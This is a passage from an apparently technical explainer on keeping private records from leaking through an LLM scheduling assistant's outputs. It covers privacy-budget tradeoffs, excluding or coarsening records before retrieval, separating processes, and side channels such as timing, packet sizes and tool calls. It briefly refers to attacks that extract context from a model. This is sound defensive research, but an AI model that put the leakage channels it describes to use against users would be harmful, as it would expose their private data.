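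Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest practical defenses against their own attacks, such as rejecting texts that appear cut off and refusing to limit replies to one word. These take little effort and are probably worth having, but they target known attacks, and an attacker can look for new ones.

### A useful record has to change some output

If a record never changes the probability of any output, loading it is pointless. Suppose that without record 2 the assistant would offer Thursday at 14:00 in 40% of its replies. With ε = 0.1, it must still offer that hour in at least 36% of its replies when record 2 is loaded, so Nadia would often be double-booked. Reducing these offers to 1% of replies requires an ε of at least 3.7. Tom could then gain an advantage of 0.39 by checking whether the reply offers that hour.

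The simplest defense is not to load the record, for example by excluding medical records from colleagues' requests, as suggested earlier. The software has to exclude them before retrieval. If it retrieved two records and then deleted the medical one, the context would be shorter whenever such a record existed, and its absence might affect the reply. Excluding medical records before retrieval reduces Tom's advantage to zero, but the assistant may then offer him a time when Nadia is at the hospital.

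Loading a coarser version of the record solves that problem. The assistant needs to know that Nadia is busy on Thursday from 14:00, but not why. If "cardiology appointment" and "dental appointment" both become exactly "busy", the context is identical in both cases, so no attacker can tell them apart from the reply. Tom may still learn that she is busy, which Nadia has to accept if she wants him to have a useful answer. The replacement should follow a fixed rule, because a language model asked to summarise the appointment might add that she could be tired afterwards. Deleting only the name of a condition is not enough, as the earlier tests with glucose monitors and insulin showed.

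When a task needs the full record, the operator can restrict who receives outputs that depend on it. One process could read the medical record and advise Nadia privately, while another could write to Tom using only her free and busy hours. This protects her only if nothing else passes from the first process to the second. If the assistant paused to ask Nadia's permission only when a medical record was involved, Tom could infer from the pause that there was one.

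### Channels that a guarantee on text leaves open

A proof covers only the observations it includes. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores before retrieval picks the top k passages. Its guarantee covers the scores and the selection, so the model can still reveal what it reads in the selected passages. Conversely, a guarantee on the final text leaves all of these uncovered:

- response times, cache hits and reported token counts
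- the sizes and timing of encrypted packets
- searches, website visits and calls to other tools
- clicks and choices on forms
- traces on shared hardware.

A private method can also add new signals. If the number of prompts depends on how many records are relevant, the response time may too.

To extend a guarantee to another channel, the operator must also hide or randomise that channel's signal, for example by always running the same number of prompts and padding every response to a fixed length and time. Isonomy hides cache hits in this way. Under basic composition, the privacy losses from the channels add up. If the operator keeps a record out of the index that a request searches, every channel is covered for that request, because nothing the agent then does can depend on the record.
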